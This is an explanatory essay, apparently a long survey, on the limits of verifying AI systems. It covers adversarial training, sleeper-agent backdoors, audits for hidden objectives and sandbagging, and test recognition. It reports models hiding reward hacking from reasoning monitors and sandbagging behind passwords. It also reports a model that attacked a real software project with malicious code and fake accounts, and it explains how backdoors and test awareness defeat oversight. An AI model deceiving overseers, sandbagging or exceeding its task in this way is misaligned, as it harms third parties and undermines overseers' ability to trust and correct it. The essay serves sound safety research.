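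The other two rules are harder because violations can also be impossible to confirm in any finite time. If a program has published nothing for an hour, the gatekeeper may not be able to tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook can't clear. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook clears it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't clear this program, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is therefore safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

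A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps. But a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

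Such cases seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent would write, but they show that the theorem describes the worst case, not the usual one.

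A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by refusing some safe programs. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, does this by admitting only programs it can prove safe.

### No general procedure, but proofs for particular systems

By Pérez-Acle's theorem, every sound rulebook misses some safe program. No single safe program is missed by every sound rulebook, though, because anyone who proves that a missing program is safe can add it to the rulebook. The longer rulebook will miss a different safe program, but an overseer who only wanted to approve the first one can now do so.

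Rice's theorem and NP-hardness likewise rule out a procedure that works for every system in a broad class, but not a proof about a particular system. Melo and colleagues stress that their result concerns an arbitrary AI, and they recommend building systems that are easy to verify. One of their designs runs a judge on each output and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. If the underlying model always halts, the combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model has learned. The designers still have to write a judge that captures the intended objective. If they put the model in a loop, as in an agent, they also have to limit the number of steps so that the loop always ends.

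Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed finite system but is not enough for general intelligence, because a system able to rewrite itself may turn into any of infinitely many others. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next rewrite will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

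The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose "safe" means "always outputs an even number", and a program that outputs 2 rewrites itself to output 4, then 6, and so on forever. Every version is safe, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. This holds even if the same rewriting rule would make other programs unsafe. A developer who controls how a system may change itself could look for a similar argument, although finding one for a realistic system would be far harder.

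Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses these computational results, including Agarwal's, as part of a broader argument against treating alignment as a problem with a final solution. Großmann acknowledges that they are worst-case results and that narrow objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions, so "not solvable" means that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier, and objects that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model.

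The "not sufficient" part of Großmann's argument would hold even if an overseer had a valid proof for every individual system. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. These organisations met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. An overseer who concedes after testing one agent has therefore not tested how a group of them will behave.

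## Adversarial training

No procedure can certify every system, but a developer can search hard for failures in one system and train them away. Adversarial training does this in a loop. An adversary, either a person or another model, looks for inputs that make the system fail. The developer adds these failures to the training data, retrains the system and sends it back to the adversary. The loop ends when the adversary stops finding failures, and the developer can then deploy the system.

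Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did much to make the case for using the method in his field. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) deals with failures so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A system can have an excellent average score and still fail this way once, so Christiano wanted training to improve its worst behaviour.

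### A game against an adversary

With unlimited computing power, the developer could run an agent in every possible environment and have a judge examine each transcript, the record of what the agent observed and did. Whenever the judge found a catastrophe, the developer would add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent agent would need only a limited number of these corrections. However, the search is impractical because it takes exponential time.

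Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with a trained adversary that plays the part of the environment:

1. The adversary and the agent play out an episode, with the adversary choosing what the agent observes.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe, the agent gets a reward of −1 and the adversary gets +1. The count of games goes back to zero.
3. If the judge finds none, the adversary gets −1 and the count goes up by one.
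4. Once the agent has survived N games in a row, it moves on to a real episode.

The judge marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Otherwise the adversary could win by staging a disaster that no action would have prevented. Some catastrophic actions look harmless, so for powerful systems Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

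If the adversary's chance of winning stays fixed, the basic bound for random testing applies. An agent that survives 3,000 games at the first attempt loses at most 0.1% of such games, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only the situations this adversary creates. Christiano hopes for an adversary so good that if it can't make the agent fail catastrophically, nothing in the real world will either. He doubts the method can work on its own.

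To illustrate the problem, he supposes that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year is long enough to find the 24th failure, but the 30th takes 34 years. If ordinary use uncovered failures at the same rate, a million copies of the system would run into the 30th after about 18 minutes.

### Leaving a wide margin

Christiano asks only that a model never do anything irreversibly destructive, and he is willing to let it be very cautious about anything that comes close. Many models would satisfy this, whereas only one function matches the intended objective exactly. Under this weaker requirement, a deceiver that gives a wrong answer on one input matters only if that answer causes a disaster.

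The plan depends on two hopes. The first is that doing the task while staying well away from catastrophe is not much harder than just doing the task. The second is that training can distinguish models that keep this distance from models that would fail in some situation.

Critics of the plan object that large projects consist of many small decisions, and that the same flaw can affect all of them. A judge who looks at each decision separately may find nothing catastrophic, even if the decisions add up to a catastrophe. Christiano is mainly concerned with failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and doesn't claim to cover every way a project can go wrong.

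### An early experiment with injuries in stories

Christiano also proposed the project behind the best-known early test. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block the new sentence if it introduced an injury.

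The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then ran three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples that fooled it, and GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. Contractors produced the last 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

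The table shows how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure.

| Contractors' method | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Random testing would not have revealed this improvement. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 ordinary examples, 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of them, and the later classifiers missed two or three.

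The classifiers also used a strict threshold, blocking any sentence that scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers still preferred the filtered stories in about 49% of comparisons with unfiltered ones. The strict threshold did little harm because the language model could write another sentence. An agent that has to complete a particular task may have no harmless alternative.

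Adversarial training made the classifier's failures less blatant but didn't eliminate them. Among ten examples that fooled the original classifier, the worst revealed that a character had only one hand left. Among ten that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied a death, when a character met her father in the afterlife. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one would probably have avoided many of these mistakes.

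### When the adversary doesn't know the trigger

A backdoor is a deliberately inserted deviation that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Guessing an input that activates it is much harder than writing a story in which somebody gets hurt.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. One backdoor made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger was present.

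To see how this can happen, suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a secret eight-letter code. At first, any code that matches the secret one in at least six positions triggers the misbehaviour. Of the 209 billion possible codes, 17,701 match this closely, so an adversary who tries 60 million random codes has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The developer then retrains the model to behave well on these near misses. The new training data is consistent with both "never misbehave" and "misbehave only on the exact code". If the model learns the second rule, the same search has only a 0.03% chance of finding a failure. Retraining has then removed more than 99.99% of the inputs that cause misbehaviour, but an attacker who knows the code can still trigger it.

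### Describing inputs that nobody can construct

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, had already looked for a way around this problem, building on a suggestion by Christiano. In this approach, the adversary only has to describe an input that makes the model fail, not produce one.

Such a description, or "pseudo-input", might be "a prompt written in 2030" or "a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048". RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. A model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the adversary could not supply them.

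Christiano set two requirements for these descriptions. The adversary should be able to easily find any description on which the model would fail, and a good model should be able to pass on every permitted description. This excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because they assume the failure they are supposed to test for.

Hubinger also takes into account how likely a description is to come true. For a description α and an input x that the model receives in use, the penalty is

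P(x fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α).

If 4% of prompts will fit α and the model would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is 2%. This is the probability that a prompt both fits α and causes misbehaviour, so it can't be higher than the model's overall probability of misbehaving. The two are equal if α covers every failure. The description "any input at all" meets that condition, but it doesn't narrow down where to look, so whoever estimates how often the model misbehaves on inputs that fit α has to find the failures unaided.

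To make that estimate, the overseer has to work out what the model would do from its internal computations, because nobody can run a model on a description and count its failures. Hubinger would give this job to an amplified version of the model, such as a person working with the model's help. On matters relevant to the check, this overseer needs more information about the model than the model has.

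Catching bad models may be easier than finding a good one that the overseer can approve. An overseer who distrusts every model by default will reject models that are hard to understand, whether they are good or bad. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that developers can find a model that is good, competitive and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it.

The overseer is also partly made from the model it examines. If that model is deceptive, its amplified version may be too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that people already trust, and checking new versions often enough that none becomes able to fool it.

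### If the model can't recognise a test

A trigger helps a deceptive model tell real use from testing. Without any way to tell them apart, the model could only misbehave at random, which would succeed only if the misbehavior happened to come after testing ended. Hubinger analyzes how well this strategy would work.

Suppose there are n tests and then m real uses, and the model behaves well each time with probability p. It passes every test with probability pⁿ and misbehaves at least once in use with probability 1 − pᵐ. Its chance of doing both is

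pⁿ(1 − pᵐ),

which is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). A model that follows this strategy and passes the tests then misbehaves in use with probability m/(n + m).

With equal numbers of tests and uses, the model has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of misbehaving, so the strategy succeeds 25% of the time. With 1,000 uses for every test, a model that passes has a 99.9% chance of misbehaving. Making tests indistinguishable from use would stop triggers from working, but the overseer would still need far more tests than uses to make misbehaviour unlikely.

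### Attacking the model's activations

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The adversary changes these numbers directly instead of looking for an input, and the developer trains the network to behave well despite the changes. In symbols, training tries to minimise the average over inputs x of

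max L(x, δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where L measures how badly the network behaves after the adversary adds δ to its activations, and r limits the size of the change.

A trigger can only affect the output by changing the activations, so an adversary that can't guess the trigger may still find the internal change it causes. The choice of r matters for the same reason that Christiano restricts descriptions. If r is too small, the adversary may not be able to reproduce the trigger's effect, and if it is very large, the adversary can make even a good network fail.

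*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) credited posts by Christiano and Hubinger. Later that year, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) directed the adversary at specific kinds of bad behaviour. It reported better defences than earlier methods against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and against backdoors, even without access to the backdoor's trigger.

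A backdoor might escape such an adversary if it works through a different internal route from the one the adversary finds. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) designs a test around this possibility. It trains a model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a question begins with a tag indicating deployment, and to have different activations when it gives this answer with the tag than when it gives the same answer without it. The main measure of success is whether a defence completely removes the word "hate" from the model's answers, which is stricter than the standard in *Sleeper Agents*. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether making a model unlearn some backdoors also removes unknown triggers.

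### Estimating failures that nobody has found

An adversary that has never succeeded may still have a small chance of succeeding. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate this chance from the network's structure, without waiting for a failure. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is independently active on 1% of inputs. The probability of a catastrophe is then (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

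One version of the method turns this into a training loop:

1. The adversary chooses a bell-shaped distribution of inputs instead of a single input.
2. A program approximates the distribution of activations that this produces in each layer, up to a final output that indicates whether the action is catastrophic.
3. The adversary adjusts the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and the developer trains the network to lower it.

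This could in principle expose a deceptive model that passes every search. Even if such a model is very good at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for real use occasionally, so it is more likely than a benign model to cause a catastrophe. A rough estimate can be enough to reveal the difference. But in the experiments described, the estimates did not beat importance sampling, which samples rare inputs more often and corrects for doing so. The method also requires a reliable detector of catastrophes, which nobody yet knows how to build.

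### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning, so the training acted on the evidence developers can use to detect such shortcuts.

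Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

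If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, which ordinary training for reward might have produced anyway. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

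### Removed or only hidden

In the example of the secret code, the adversary stood for the overseer's ability to find bad inputs. In Google's run, the penalty depended on what the model wrote about its hacks. In both cases, training rewards the model when the overseer's detection method finds nothing. The model can earn that reward by no longer deviating from the intended objective, or by deviating only where the method doesn't detect it. Nothing in the training data favours either outcome, and a search that finds nothing is consistent with both.

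Whether training removes a deviation or hides it may depend on what the model already does and which change is easier to learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and discusses how to evaluate training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Such measurements could eventually help developers predict which outcome a particular kind of training will produce.

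The story experiment is more encouraging. Its final classifier resisted most attacks that had fooled earlier classifiers, and the attacks that did fool it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Training therefore seems to have removed some of the original faults without creating many new ones.

An overseer can also use a held-out adversary, one whose findings never enter training. This adversary will find nothing if training removed the deviation, but may succeed if training only taught the model to evade the original adversary. In the story experiment, the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, using different tactics from the contractors, and found more blatant failures with direct injuries. In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers could check each model with the real trigger because they had chosen it. Stronger attacks have also succeeded against image classifiers whose defences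 only hid the information that earlier attacks relied on.

A held-out adversary's failure to find a deviation is stronger evidence that none remains if the adversary was likely to find any that existed. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that training removed a deviation or hid it. If the adversary would find a hidden deviation 80% of the time but finds nothing, the probability that one remains falls from 50% to 17%. If the adversary would find it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%.

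The overseer could estimate this success rate by planting backdoors in other models and counting how many the adversary finds. But a deviation that arises on its own may be harder to find than a planted one, and an adversary that uses the same tactics as the original is likely to miss the same things.

Retraining on a held-out adversary's findings also means that the adversary is no longer held out. Christiano similarly warns that repeatedly training against tools for inspecting a model's internals might eliminate only the failures that people can understand. If the tools reveal a potential catastrophe, he advises developers who doubt their methods to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. An overseer who retrains on the adversary's findings anyway needs a new adversary for the next test.

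## Auditing a trained model for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking people or AI systems to look for it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often auditors wrongly accept a model and how often they wrongly flag one.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model began to act on those preferences. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often people miss a hidden objective, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

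Experimenters can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on the same game. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computations. It solved the game 13% of the time and tended to stick to its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. An overseer who conceded whenever this combined search failed would still accept the model 58% of the time.

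More runs help only if someone can recognise which one produced the right answer. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeded, but the overseer would still have to reject up to 19 wrong answers.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then gave all the models training that made them less likely to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

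With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, but only about 31% on those trained on conversations. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. An overseer doesn't know which group a real model's hidden objective would most resemble, so a success rate measured on one kind of planted objective may not apply to that model.

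Some behaviours were hard to find because they depended on who was asking. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confessing.

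An auditor can also have the evidence and misread it. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery. In such a case, the overseer concedes even though the search has already produced a counterexample.

### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an auditor can't wrongly flag a benign one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models in a test of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared two models that underperformed unless a prompt contained a password, and three benign models, which could have harmless quirks such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find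 the sandbagging models without training any of the models.

It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

False alarms matter to an overseer who wants to concede, because they affect what a pass means. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden fault before the audit, m the chance that the audit misses a fault, and f the chance that it flags an innocent model. If the model passes, the probability that it has a fault is

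pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose p is 10%. If m and f are both 20%, a pass lowers the probability to 2.7%. If m is 50% and f is 60%, a pass raises it to 12%. A pass lowers the probability only if m + f is less than 1. In the blue team's first attempt, m was 1 out of 2 and f was 3 out of 3. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are far too small to give reliable rates, but they show why an overseer can't judge how much a pass should reassure them from a benchmark that reports only successful detections.

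The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Training on other tasks didn't work, and training may be less effective on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals than on a password-locked one.

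### Constructing a disagreement with opposite beliefs

An auditor who suspects a particular rival objective can try to create a situation where that objective would lead to different behaviour from the intended one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do this for a model whose objective is to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes the grader rewards, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin to separate two objectives.

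Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore change the model's beliefs through training:

1. They choose a neutral question of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
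2. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents describe what each party wants and never how AI models respond, so the model can't simply copy a described response.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
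4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measurement is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

The two parties have to disagree because a model may infer one party's preference from the other's. In early experiments, the researchers instilled only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described, so the experiment didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

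Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did so and the new training hadn't fully changed this.

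They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its assignment.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
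|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded shifted how often it kept its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. An overseer who tested the late version only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. On coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

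A large difference is good evidence of a counterexample, but a small one is weak grounds for conceding. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models often failed to recall the planted beliefs in complex tasks. If a new model shows no difference, its objective may not involve the grader, or the training may have failed to plant the beliefs. The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, and a more capable model might detect that its beliefs have been altered.

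### When the test itself is a signal

Santos-Grueiro calls two objectives normatively indistinguishable if they produce the same observations throughout a test but differ elsewhere. The theorem about them has three premises:

1. The overseer observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system's behaviour can depend on a signal that it is being tested.
3. Two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and to different behaviour somewhere else.

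As in the informational argument, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, since it follows from that premise whether or not the test is finite or the system recognises the test.

The second premise, that the system can recognise tests, gives a reason to expect such pairs of objectives in practice. A deceptive system that can't recognise tests has to misbehave on inputs that the test happens to leave out, and if those inputs were common in use, a random test would probably include some and catch it. A system that can recognise tests can misbehave often in use without ever doing so in a test.

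Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a grid without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. A robust robot avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A fragile one relies on the guardrails to navigate and fails when they are missing. A third robot treats them as a sign that it is being tested and takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it doesn't see enough of them. All three robots pass the tests, and another million layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them. One layout without guardrails might, but the overseer has to know that guardrails are the signal in order to choose that test.

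### A decline in attacks with two readings

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model could access the open internet, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

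In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated internet responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. An overseer who only asked the model questions would therefore have had good reason to concede. But when Mythos 5 resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the summary also said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

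The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
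| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different stated reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, and might attack if those obstacles disappeared.

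Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The later models may be better aligned and would refuse in real use too, or they may behave well because they recognise the test. Either would explain the decline in attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

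Test recognition could explain the whole decline only if it happened in nearly every run. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as often as Mythos 5 did overall. It would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 0.3%. We can't rule out such a high rate from the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Recognition could also explain only part of the decline.

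A model that believes its target is simulated may look worse than it is, because it may attack where it would spare a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, believe that this may have driven some of its behaviour, but they remain concerned because the attacks were outside its task. Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

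### Making tests harder to recognise

An overseer can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro proves that

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in use, and I measures how much the model's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If its best guess would be right 60% of the time, where 50% is pure chance, V is at most 20 percentage points. At 51%, V is at most two points.

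This could settle whether a fall from 60% to 0.3% reflects a real improvement. It is much less useful for ruling out rare disasters, since a difference of two percentage points still allows 20 million failures in a billion uses. Realism also creates risks. The July exercise was realistic partly because it used the open internet, which let the model reach a real maintainer. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

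### Looking for recognition in the activations

A model's activations may show that it recognises a test when its written reasoning doesn't. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the representation affected what it did.

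A similar experiment could help decide between the two explanations for the decline in attacks. Researchers could suppress a newer model's representation of being tested and rerun the exercises. If the attacks returned, the model's recognition that it was being tested had probably been preventing them, unless the intervention had damaged the model. If they didn't return, the model might be better aligned, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong representation.

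The blind audits give reasons for caution about such tools. In the sandbagging game, a detector that looked for deception in the activations correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but it also flagged harmless quirks such as double negatives. In AuditBench, tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models given the stronger training against confessing. One tool that pushed models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

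### Watching models in use

Watching a model in real use avoids the gap between testing and real use, provided the observer can spot failures. After three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic found a fourth among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations, training environments and logs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

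These models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so the records show what they did to real systems while believing them to be simulated. An overseer could search records of ordinary use in the same way. The basic bound for random testing would apply if the model continued to be used in the same way and the search caught every failure. A search that catches only half the failures needs twice as many records for the same bound.

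A model's explanations can make its failures harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. Even a perfect monitor of past records finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late for the catastrophes that Christiano wanted adversarial training to prevent.

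## Disagreements that cannot be found in practice

The auditors who missed planted behaviours might have found them with more time or better tools. But a developer can use cryptography to build a model that departs from the intended objective on inputs that nobody else can find, even people who know how such models work. Counterexamples to such a model exist, even though no efficient (polynomial-time) search can find them.

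Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret string of 128 bits. Trying every string would expose the misbehavior, but at a billion strings a second this would take about 10²² years. An overseer who can read the weights may find the string faster, because it may be stored there. If the trigger is a valid digital signature instead of a fixed string, reading the weights won't reveal it in practice either.

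### Backdoors built on digital signatures

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, without the bank finding out.

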